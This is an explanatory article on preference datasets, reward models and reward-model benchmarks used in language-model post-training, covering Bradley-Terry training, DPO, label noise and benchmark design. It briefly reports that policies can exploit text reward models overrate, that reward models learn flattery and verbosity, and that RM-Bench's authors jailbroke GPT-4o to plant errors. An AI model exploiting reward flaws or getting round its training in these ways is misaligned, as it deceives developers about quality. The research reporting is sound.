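# Preference and Evaluation Datasets in Language-Model Post-Training, and How Far Their Scores Carry Over

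## How preference data, reward models and evaluations fit together after instruction tuning

Post-training is the work developers do on a language model after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models of the same size on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with governors, senators and scraps of web page. The post-trained Tülu 3 405B answers in two sentences and stops.

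Lambert sorts post-training into three methods. Instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference tuning trains it on judgements about which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest method, trains it on the results of a program that checks whether a maths answer or a piece of code is right. Preference tuning handles qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear. It works because people and models can judge which of two answers is better far more easily than they can write the better one.

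OpenAI's InstructGPT set the classic order in 2022: instruction tuning, then training a reward model on preferences, then reinforcement learning against that reward model. Recipes in 2026 have many more rounds and spend a growing share of compute on reinforcement learning, but they still use preference data. For instance, the final stage of DeepSeek R1's training combined verifiable rewards with preference-based reward models.

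### From instruction tuning to a reward model

Tülu 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a convenient example because Ai2 published its training recipe and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) later paired the instruction-tuned version with 113 reward models.

Ai2 tuned Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about a million instruction examples, most of them synthetic. This training still uses next-word prediction, but only the words of the answer count towards the loss.

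The next stage uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The mix for the 8B model holds about 270,000 pairs. A wide pool of models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o picked the better one in each pair as an LLM judge (a general language model prompted to grade or compare answers). InstructGPT used human labellers instead. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the move towards AI labels largely to the cost of human ones.

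In preference data, "chosen" means only that an answer is better than the other one shown, and both can be wrong. Annotators often record how strongly they prefer an answer (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale), but developers usually reduce this to a single bit before training.

Developers then use the pairs to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a prompt. They usually take a language model, often the instruction-tuned one, and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. A generative reward model instead writes out a judgement before giving its verdict.

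### What a reward score means

A label records only which answer won, so training needs a rule that connects two scores to one win. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and was made for paired comparisons in general. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The model sets the chance that the chosen answer wins at

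$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

and the loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is about 0.69 and the loss is about 0.37. If the annotator had preferred the other answer, the same scores would give a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs, and the pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on each update.

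This is a strong simplification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what the model assumes: preferences are transitive and determined by a single number, their probability depends only on the difference between scores, and comparisons are independent and unaffected by who labelled them. Real data often breaks these assumptions. If one annotator likes brevity and another likes detail, no single score can represent both, and the reward model will learn some blend of the two.

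Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives 11.2 and 10.4, which still differ by 0.8, so the probability and the loss do not change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a proposition that adding any constant that depends only on the prompt leaves every Bradley-Terry probability unchanged. The constant can differ between prompts and between reward models, so a 1.2 on one prompt and a 0.4 on another do not establish which answer is better. Similarly, a 5.0 from one reward model and a 1.2 from another do not establish that the first model rates the answer more highly.

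Even the gaps between scores are a poor basis for comparing reward models. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun and Shen (2024) argue that later optimisation only needs the reward model to rank answers correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would do. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped a share of the labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models on the result. With 30% of labels flipped, 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90% of their peak accuracy, although this overstates how much they retained because guessing already scores 50%. The predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5, which means the gaps between scores had shrunk even though much of the ordering survived.

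### Using the reward model, or doing without one

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which requires no further training of the language model. The language model generates N answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward score. Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers to each test prompt with Tülu 3 8B SFT, then used each reward model in turn to select one. Only the ranking of answers to the same prompt matters, so adding an arbitrary constant to all their scores doesn't change which answer is selected.

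In data filtering, or rejection sampling, the developer fine-tunes the model on the best-scoring answers. Lambert describes two ways to select them: take the best answer to each prompt, or pool all the answers and take the best K overall. Under the pooled rule, adding a constant to every score on one prompt can change the selection. In his toy example, with five prompts and four answers to each, the top five overall include two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. If 1 is added to every score on the fifth prompt, its answers take four of the five places. The Bradley-Terry loss would be identical in both cases, so the reward model's training does not favour either selection.

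Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the language model by reinforcement learning. The policy, meaning the model under training, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Reward models are imperfect, and a policy that chases their scores without restraint will find text they overrate. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

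$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the instruction-tuned one. The constant $\beta$ controls the penalty for moving (Malik and colleagues used 0.05). Adding a constant to all scores on a prompt still doesn't change the best policy, but rescaling the scores now does. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Two reward models with identical accuracy can therefore lead to different policies at the same settings.

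Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective and skips the separate reward model. The derivation rests on a known solution. For any reward function, the policy that maximises the objective above is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x, y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly, because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is one of those constants that drop out of a Bradley-Terry comparison. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

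$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO trains the policy to raise the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with the reference model as the baseline. The log-ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's acts as an implicit reward, so researchers can test a DPO-trained model as a reward model. Zhong and colleagues note that such models generally perform worse than explicit reward models.

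The last stage is evaluation of the tuned language model on a separate set of prompts and tasks. On nine tasks from Ai2's suite, Tülu 3 8B SFT averages 54.1 and the DPO version 60.3; the best PPO run by Malik and colleagues scored higher than the DPO version. These are downstream scores, which measure the language model that a reward model or preference dataset helped to produce. A reward model's own test score is measured separately.

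### Accuracy and correlation

Reward models are usually tested on pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher. Guessing gives 50%. Some tests use more answers per prompt. In most of *RewardBench 2*, the model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones. Guessing there gives 25%, so 60% is a better result than 60% on pairs. Accuracy ignores margins, so a chosen answer that scores higher by 0.01 counts as much as one that scores higher by 5.

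To compare two tests, researchers score the same models on both and compute a correlation. Pearson correlation runs from -1 to 1 and measures how close the paired scores lie to a straight line. Rank correlation discards the scores and keeps only the order. Take five invented reward models:

| Reward model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 62 |
| B | 82 | 64 |
| C | 70 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 42 |
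| E | 54 | 32 |

The two tests agree on everything except the order of A and B. Spearman's rho works from the difference $d$ between each model's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

Kendall's tau is based on whether the tests put each pair of models in the same order. Five models make ten pairs, and the tests put nine in the same order and one in reverse, so tau is (9 - 1)/10 = 0.8. If A and B traded scores on Test 2, both rank correlations would be exactly 1. Pearson correlation is about 0.99 with or without the swap, because the swap involves only two points.

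None of these measures reflects the fall in the average from 70 to 50. A ranking can stay the same while every score drops. The measures also depend heavily on which models are compared. With only A, B and C included, rho falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and tau from 0.8 to 0.33, though no model's score has changed. A high correlation across models that range from very poor to excellent is therefore weak evidence about the ranking of the best models, which are usually the ones that matter to a developer choosing a reward model.

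### Four claims that go by the name of transfer

Transfer is the degree to which a score, ranking or learned reward obtained on one dataset holds on another. The term covers four separate claims, and evidence for one can be nearly useless for supporting another.

| What should hold | Measured first on | Then on |
|---|---|---|
| What a reward model has learned | Held-out pairs from its training dataset | Pairs from a different dataset |
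| A ranking of reward models | One reward-model test | Another reward-model test |
| A reward model's test score | A reward-model test | The downstream score of the language model |
| A ranking of language models | One evaluation of language models | Another such evaluation |

To test whether a learned reward holds on other data, Shen and colleagues trained on one preference dataset and measured accuracy on held-out pairs from it and on RewardBench, a general reward-model test. More training data raised accuracy on the held-out pairs, but on RewardBench it often made no difference and sometimes lowered accuracy.

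Malik and colleagues scored 17 of their own reward models on five tests (counting the two halves of one benchmark separately) and found Pearson correlations between 0.89 and 0.98 among the scores. For reward models from other developers, scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less closely. They suggest this may be because developers had been tuning their models to the older test.

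How well a reward model's score predicts downstream results depends on how the model is used. Across the 113 reward models, the average *RewardBench 2* score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with average performance under best-of-16 sampling. With PPO, the score was only a rough guide to performance, and mainly at the low end.

Rankings of language models can disagree even when no reward model is involved. Lambert points out that tuning on a few thousand instruction examples can raise a model's scores on chat evaluations such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, but that these gains do not always extend to harder capabilities. A model tuned this way could rise on a chat leaderboard without rising on one that tests those capabilities.

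A test that correlates with a second test may not predict downstream scores, even if the second test does. If both correlations are 0.9 (Pearson), the correlation between the first test and downstream scores is only guaranteed to be at least 0.62. If both are 0.7, it may not even be positive. Tests can also agree because they miss the same things. The other benchmarks that Malik and colleagues checked, like their own, tracked best-of-N results well but corresponded poorly to results after PPO.

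## The preference datasets used to train reward models

General-domain datasets for training reward models range from about 10,000 pairs in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 to the 40 million that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered from more than 40 public sources in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. A reward model learns the judge's standard from the kind of answers the judge saw. Knowing who wrote the answers and who judged them is therefore more useful than knowing the dataset's size, which indicates little about what the model will learn.

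| Dataset | Approximate size | Prompts | Answers | Label | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT comparisons (OpenAI, 2021) | 20,000 pairs | Mostly questions from a Reddit forum | GPT-3 with a web browser | Graded human comparison | One type of task |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic, 2022) | 170,000 pairs | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's early models | A crowdworker's choice | Crowdworkers often disagreed with Anthropic's researchers |
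| Stanford Human Preferences (2023) | 385,000 pairs | Reddit posts | Reddit users | Net votes | Votes also reward jokes and local taste |
| Chatbot Arena votes (from 2023) | 33,000 in the first release, over 100,000 in later ones | Visitors to the site | Many developers' models | A visitor's vote | Unvetted voters who favour length and formatting |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | 64,000 prompts, 256,000 answers | Six existing collections | 17 models, four per prompt | GPT-4's marks on four aspects | One judge, and some faulty marks |
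| HelpSteer2 (NVIDIA, 2024) | 10,000 pairs | Mostly logged ChatGPT conversations | Mostly language models | Human marks on five aspects | Small |
| Tülu 3 preference mix, 8B (Ai2, 2024) | 270,000 pairs | Instruction-tuning prompts and others | Many models, including Tülu 3 | GPT-4o's marks | One judge |
| Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K (2024) | 80,000 pairs | Existing datasets | Mostly language models | Human and automatic | First version overlapped with a test set |
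| HelpSteer3 (NVIDIA, 2025) | 40,000 pairs | Logged chatbot conversations | Language models | Human score from -3 to 3, with reasons | A tenth of the pairs have no winner |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 data (2025) | 40 million pairs, 26 million kept | Over 40 public sources | Varies by source | Human, LLM judge and reward model | Models made most of the filtering decisions |

### Datasets with human judges

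For HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless"), crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and picked the more helpful of two answers at each turn. In a separate part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which became the rejected one. Anthropic deliberately let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Its researchers judged a sample of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The two parts also conflict, because refusals are often preferred in the harmlessness data but rejected in the helpfulness data. Some developers train only on the helpfulness data.

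WebGPT's labellers compared pairs of answers that a version of GPT-3 had written using a text browser. The answers included quotations from their sources. Most questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for plain-language explanations. A reward model trained only on these pairs would have very few examples of code, casual chat or refusals in its training data.

Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. It supplies prompts from real users and answers from many developers' models, but nobody checks whether a voter read both answers or could tell which was correct. Voters also tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers, so the site introduced style control, a statistical correction for those features.

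Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) differs from all of these because people wrote the answers as well as judging them. Each pair consists of two Reddit comments on the same post. Earlier comments have longer to collect votes, so SHP includes only pairs in which the later comment had the higher score. This removes one bias, but votes are still not a measure of helpfulness, and Reddit comments are quite unlike the answers a reward model will have to score.

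NVIDIA paid for more detailed labels in its HelpSteer series. In HelpSteer2, at least three annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Complexity and verbosity describe an answer more than they measure its quality, so a developer has to decide how to turn the ratings into a preference.

HelpSteer3 records annotators' preferences directly. NVIDIA took prompts from logged chatbot conversations, covering general questions, science and technology, code, and languages other than English. Language models wrote two answers to each prompt. Several annotators compared the answers on a seven-step scale from -3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with 0 meaning they are about the same, and explained their choice in writing. NVIDIA combined the scores into one preference per pair.

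For ordinary Bradley-Terry training, a score of -2 makes the first answer "chosen", and a score of 0 gives no pair. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) dropped the zeros and had 36,000 of the 40,000 pairs left. The strength of preference can still be useful. In its own work on HelpSteer2, NVIDIA tried multiplying each pair's loss by the strength. In the earlier example, where a score gap of 0.8 gave a loss of 0.37, a strong preference of 3 would raise the loss to 1.11, while a slight preference of 1 would leave it unchanged.

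HelpSteer3's written reasons can also be used to evaluate reward models. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a generative reward model that lists the differences between two answers before judging them, then used the reasons to check whether those were the differences people had cared about.

### How UltraFeedback turns marks into pairs

UltraFeedback used GPT-4 instead of people to judge answers. A group led from Tsinghua University took about 64,000 prompts from six existing datasets. For each prompt, four models from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written justification. It also gave each answer a critique and an overall score out of 10.

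At this point the dataset contains marks and no pairs. Here are invented marks for one prompt:

| Answer | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.25 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 |

The four answers make six possible pairs, but A and B have the same mean mark, so comparing by mean mark leaves five. The same GPT-4 marks can also yield opposite labels, since a developer who judged by truthfulness alone would prefer B to A, while one who judged by helpfulness would prefer A.

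Another option is to keep one pair per prompt, with the best answer as "chosen" and one of the other three, picked at random, as "rejected". Hugging Face did this with the overall scores and got about 61,000 pairs. Taking every pair without a tie gives about 340,000 from the same set of prompts and answers, and a high-scoring answer can appear in three of them. The description "trained on UltraFeedback" is therefore incomplete without the rule used to make the pairs.

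Some scores were also faulty. Argilla found answers that had an overall score of 10 alongside a scathing critique, and it released a cleaned version of the dataset that uses the mean of the scores for individual aspects instead.

Ai2 built the Tülu 3 preference mix largely with UltraFeedback's method, on a larger scale. GPT-4o rated four answers per prompt on the same aspects UltraFeedback used, and Ai2 paired the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one. The main change was to include answers from the Tülu 3 models, which makes the training pairs more like the text that later training has to improve.

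### What goes into a mixture

Few developers train a reward model on one dataset. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, list the contents of a popular mixture from RLHFlow, an open project on reinforcement learning from human feedback:

| Source | Pairs | Share | What decided the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | 42.7% | GPT-4's marks |
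| UltraInteract (reasoning problems) | 161,927 | 20.3% | Mainly whether the reasoning was correct |
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | 115,396 | 14.5% | Crowdworkers |
| SHP | 93,301 | 11.7% | Reddit votes |
| HelpSteer (the first version) | 37,131 | 4.7% | Annotators' marks |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 26,874 | 3.4% | Expert annotators |
| Distilabel-Capybara (multi-turn chat) | 14,811 | 1.9% | GPT-4 |
| Distilabel-Orca (instructions) | 6,926 | 0.9% | GPT-4 |

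The total is 796,391 pairs. Human judgements account for about 34% of them, and for only 23% without the Reddit votes. UltraFeedback supplies 43% of the pairs under the all-pairs rule, but with one pair per prompt it would supply only 12%, or about 61,000 of some 517,000. Each pair contributes equally to the average loss, so the all-pairs rule gives GPT-4's preferences far more weight in the reward model, even if nobody intended it.

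Preference datasets also differ in the subjects their prompts cover. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used Llama 3.3 70B to classify the prompts in the Tülu 3 mix, UltraFeedback, ORPO (a community mixture named after a training method) and a version of HelpSteer. Requests for information were the largest category in all four, from 37% of ORPO to 51% of HelpSteer. Mathematics made up 29% of ORPO and 17% of the Tülu 3 mix. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2 to 6%, so a reward model trained on any of these sets gets little training in scoring such answers. The Llama model also rated more than three-quarters of the prompts in the Tülu 3 mix, UltraFeedback and ORPO as good or excellent, but rated 35% of HelpSteer's as average or below. Those ratings come from one LLM judge, and vague prompts are not necessarily bad for training,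 since real users write many of them.

Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, from the Chinese company Skywork AI, is a much smaller mixture that combines HelpSteer2 with several sets of model-written pairs. Chen and colleagues say it went through rule-based filtering and human verification, but Liu and colleagues, who work at Skywork, describe the training data of that generation as mainly unfiltered human preferences and automatically curated synthetic data. The Skywork account seems safer to follow because it comes from the developer and is less flattering.

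These mixtures share many sources. HelpSteer2 is part of the Skywork set, UltraFeedback's prompts reappear in the Tülu 3 mix, and Liu and colleagues included both the Skywork set and RLHFlow's data in their 40 million pairs. They traced 16 of the 20 reward models then at the top of RewardBench to the same base model or to very similar training data. Results on two datasets with different names may therefore be poor evidence that a learned reward holds on new data.

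### How Skywork-Reward-V2 relabels public data

Liu and colleagues started with preference pairs that other groups had published, so their main problem was deciding which labels to trust. They used the pairs with original human labels in a first stage that involved human annotators, and the rest in an automatic second stage.

In the first stage, a language model wrote notes on each pair. The notes gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, the qualities the user would want, and a guideline for judging that pair. Human annotators then checked a subset of the pairs, starting with the 80,000 Skywork pairs, and corrected the notes. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult language models about the rest, but had to make the final decision themselves. The pairs verified by humans formed a "gold"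 set for validation, and those verified by language models formed a "silver" set for training.

The first stage ran for eight rounds, with three steps in each:

1. Train a Bradley-Terry reward model on the silver set and keep the version that is most accurate on the gold set.
2. Look for unverified pairs that resemble the reward model's mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model assigns to the human choice on a gold pair. If $p \le 0.5$, the reward model is wrong or undecided, and the pipeline retrieves the eight most similar pairs. Otherwise it retrieves $\lceil 8(1-p) \rceil$. A correct but hesitant prediction of 0.6 brings in four new pairs, and a confident 0.9 brings in one.
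3. Have several strong language models judge the retrieved pairs, with similar human-judged examples in the prompt. Each model judges a pair several times, and the pipeline combines the verdicts first within each model and then across models. It also randomises the order of the two answers.

The first stage produced about a million pairs. The second stage covered tens of millions more without human annotators. If the best reward model from the first stage gave the published winner a probability above 0.5, the pair kept its label. Otherwise, the language models judged it as in the first stage.

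Liu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. A pair could be kept if its published label matched this model's choice and the choice of either the LLM judges or the best first-stage reward model. About 5 million pairs were kept this way, bringing the total to 26 million of the 40 million pairs.

The 0.5 threshold is lenient, since a pair passes if the reward model favors the chosen response even slightly. If the original judge and the reward model both overrate long answers, a pair mislabeled for that reason can pass the filter. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their filters are biased and that some of the 14 million discarded pairs were fine. They still got further gains from the discarded pool by swapping "chosen" and "rejected". This suggests that many of those labels were reversed, at least by the standards of their benchmarks, though they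 did not check the swapped pairs by hand.

Their ablations are the best evidence here that curation can improve a reward model when adding more data does not. In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the reward model trained on the seed data. In a separate first-round experiment, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Adding human-judged examples to the language models' prompts recovered 0.9 points.

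They then varied what the human annotators had to work with:

| Training data | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Seed data only | 71.0 |
| Plus pairs judged from the conversation and answers alone | 71.4 |
| Plus pairs judged with the notes and guidelines | 72.1 |
| Plus pairs judged under the full protocol, with search and other tools | 74.2 |

Each condition used a different subset of pairs, and reward models trained on the three subsets beforehand had already differed by up to 0.6 points, more than the 0.4-point gain from unaided judgement. The results therefore support using labels from people with a search engine, code execution and a detailed guideline, rather than human labels in general. These labels also differ from Chatbot Arena votes because the annotators applied criteria that a language model had drafted and they had edited. This makes labels more consistent but, as Liu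 and colleagues say, may miss minority preferences.

### What developers have trained on since

By contrast, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used only 82,000 pairs to train the reward model for Nemotron-Cascade, a general-purpose reasoning system. They took 10,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 and the 36,000 without ties from HelpSteer3, and generated the rest, which must number about 36,000.

The generated pairs are meant to address the problem that, if the better answer usually comes from the stronger model, a reward model can learn to recognise that model's style and ignore the content. Wang and colleagues reversed the usual order by taking good answers from an older version of DeepSeek-V3 and bad ones from its stronger successor. To get a bad answer from the stronger model, they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the prompt so that it was slightly off topic, collected the answer to the rewritten prompt, and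 paired it with the original prompt. The result is well written but answers the wrong question. They had also tried telling strong models to make subtle mistakes, but this did not work.

Chen and colleagues assembled about 109,000 pairs from the 80,000 Skywork pairs, HelpSteer3 and two specialist sets, Math-DPO-10K and Code-Preference-Pairs. The first pairs correct steps in a mathematical solution with incorrect ones. The second pairs working programs with versions that contain deliberately inserted bugs. Comments that would reveal the bugs were removed.

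A large Qwen model then judged each pair, and Chen and colleagues kept only those where it agreed with the published label. (Their paper gives 109,000 as the number of pairs before this filter in one place and after it in another.) They used 50,000 pairs for supervised training. For reinforcement learning they selected 5,000 from those that the partly trained reward model judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. This excluded pairs it always got right, from which it could learn little, and pairs it always got wrong, which were more likely to be mislabeled or too hard for it to learn from.

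Both teams still rely on human labels that others collected, then generate or discard pairs themselves. Filtering by agreement removes mistakes, but it also removes pairs where a person's reasonable preference differed from the Qwen model's output.

### How often the labels are wrong

People who compare the same pair of responses often disagree about which is better. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a second group, who had produced none of its training data, agreed about 77% of the time.

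Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, that one judge identifies it with probability $a$ and another with probability $b$, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

If two equally good judges agree 73% of the time, each is right about 84% of the time. A perfect reward model would match only about 84% of one judge's labels, so an accuracy in the eighties on noisy held-out pairs may be close to the highest achievable.

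Most datasets are published with a single label per pair, which makes this calculation impossible, so Djuhera and colleagues used a reward model as the second judge. They scored every pair in their collection with FsfairX, which is built on Llama 3 8B, and counted how often the chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one. It scored higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs in the Tülu 3 mix, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. A comparison with another reward model led to similar conclusions.

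FsfairX makes mistakes too, so its disagreement with 20 to 30% of the labels does not mean that 20 to 30% of them are wrong. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it picked the labelled winner in 84.7% of RewardBench pairs but in only 63.1% of a set based on Chatbot Arena votes. If it were right 85% of the time on the training sets, the formula would put the share of correct labels between 79% and 93%. If it were right only 75% of the time, it could agree with 75% of the labels even if every label were correct.

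FsfairX is not fully independent of the data either. It was trained on an RLHFlow mixture of eight public sources, and the version that Ye and colleagues list includes both UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. Its training data may therefore have included some of the labels it was used to check, which would raise agreement. Shared biases would also raise it, since two judges that both favour long answers will agree on many pairs that they both get wrong.

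Djuhera and colleagues found fewer mismatches in Code-Preference-Pairs, where both judges have a definite bug to find. They suggest that some mismatches in other datasets come from near-identical answers, for which any label is close to arbitrary. Such errors are fairly benign, since the label-flipping experiment by Shen and colleagues showed that reward models can tolerate many random flips. Consistent errors are worse. Ye and colleagues note that verbosity, an agreeable tone and flattery can accompany the "chosen" label in training data, and a reward model can learn these features as if they were what the annotators wanted.

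Annotators can disagree without either making an error. The formula assumes that each pair has a better answer, but a pair of poems or pieces of personal advice may not have one. A single "chosen" label does not show whether an annotator was careless or had different tastes. PRISM and Community Alignment are exceptions among preference datasets because they were built to record how preferences vary between people, but neither is a standard part of the mixtures above.

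## The datasets that test reward models

Noisy labels do more harm in a test than in training, because they limit the achievable score. Until 2024, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out pairs from preference datasets such as HH-RLHF. Because annotators disagree, the highest achievable score on those sets is 60 to 70%, according to *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduced RewardBench as an alternative, a general test with answers whose faults a person can verify. Five other tests followed in 2024 and 2025.

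| Test | Size | Prompts | Source of the worse answers | What decides the label | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs, plus older test sets | Mostly from existing tests | Weaker models, inserted bugs, answers to a different prompt | Checkable faults | Pairs |
| RM-Bench | About 1,300 prompts | From existing tests | Mostly GPT-4o, with natural or planted errors | Correctness and safety | Nine pairs per prompt |
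| RMB | About 3,200 prompts, over 18,000 pairs | Mainly logged chatbot conversations | 14 models | GPT-4's marks | Pairs and lists |
| PPE, human preference | 16,038 pairs | Chatbot Arena visitors | 20 models | A visitor's vote | Pairs |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 prompts | From existing tests | Natural errors by four models | A program's check | 32 answers per prompt, also pairs |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | From existing tests | Natural errors by GPT-4o | A program's check | Pairs |
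| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | About 70% unreleased user prompts | 20 models, with natural and induced errors | Mostly correctness | One right answer in four |

### RewardBench

Many of RewardBench's comparisons are easy by design. In its Chat section (358 pairs), one subset compares answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a small early chat model, and another compares answers that scored 10 out of 10 with answers that scored 1. Chat Hard (456 pairs) compares answers closer in quality and adds pairs from LLMBar, a test designed to fool LLM judges. In the LLMBar pairs, the rejected answer is often a fluent reply to a slightly different prompt.

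Safety (740 pairs) covers harmful requests, where the chosen answer is a refusal, and harmless requests that contain alarming words, where the refusal is the rejected answer. Reasoning (1,431 pairs) compares working code with buggy code, and human-written maths solutions with a language model's faulty ones. A reward model could get some of those maths pairs right simply by giving human writing higher scores.

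The overall score is a weighted average of the section accuracies. A fifth section, made up of older preference test sets, counts half as much as the others. ArmoRM, the leading model in the 2024 results, scored

$$\frac{96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 \times 74.3}{4.5} = 89.0$$

The section weights can change the ranking. RM-Mistral-7B outscored the chat model StableLM 2 12B by 79.3 to 77.4, mostly because StableLM did slightly worse than guessing on the section made up of older test sets. Without that section, StableLM would lead by 81.0 to 79.8.

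Eighteen of the top 20 models in the 2024 results scored above 90% on Chat, so that section barely separated them. Scores on the Reasoning section soon approached the maximum too. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) report accuracies of up to 97% on the Reasoning section's component datasets. They suspect contamination, since many developers train reward models on PRM800K, the source of the section's maths pairs.

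### Separating content from style

When a test pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's, style alone can reveal which one is the chosen answer. NVIDIA tried to keep this flaw out of its training pairs. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Lengthening the wrong answer by a clause raised its score to 4.66.

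GPT-4o wrote both answers in most RM-Bench pairs. For chat prompts, Liu and colleagues used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's training) to make it insert factual errors into good answers. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and used known solutions and unit tests to pick a right one and a wrong one. For harmful requests, an uncensored Llama model wrote the dangerous answers instead.

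GPT-4o then rewrote each answer, so that every prompt has a concise, a detailed and a detailed Markdown version of both the right and the wrong answer. Comparing each right version with each wrong one gives nine pairs:

| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
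| **Right answer: Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A pair is "hard" when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average in 2024, scored 89.0 on easy pairs, 74.7 on normal pairs and 46.6 on hard ones, for an average of 70.1. The hard score is below the 50% expected from guessing. The model had some ability to detect errors, since it chose the right answer in three-quarters of pairs with matching styles, but differences in style often outweighed that ability.

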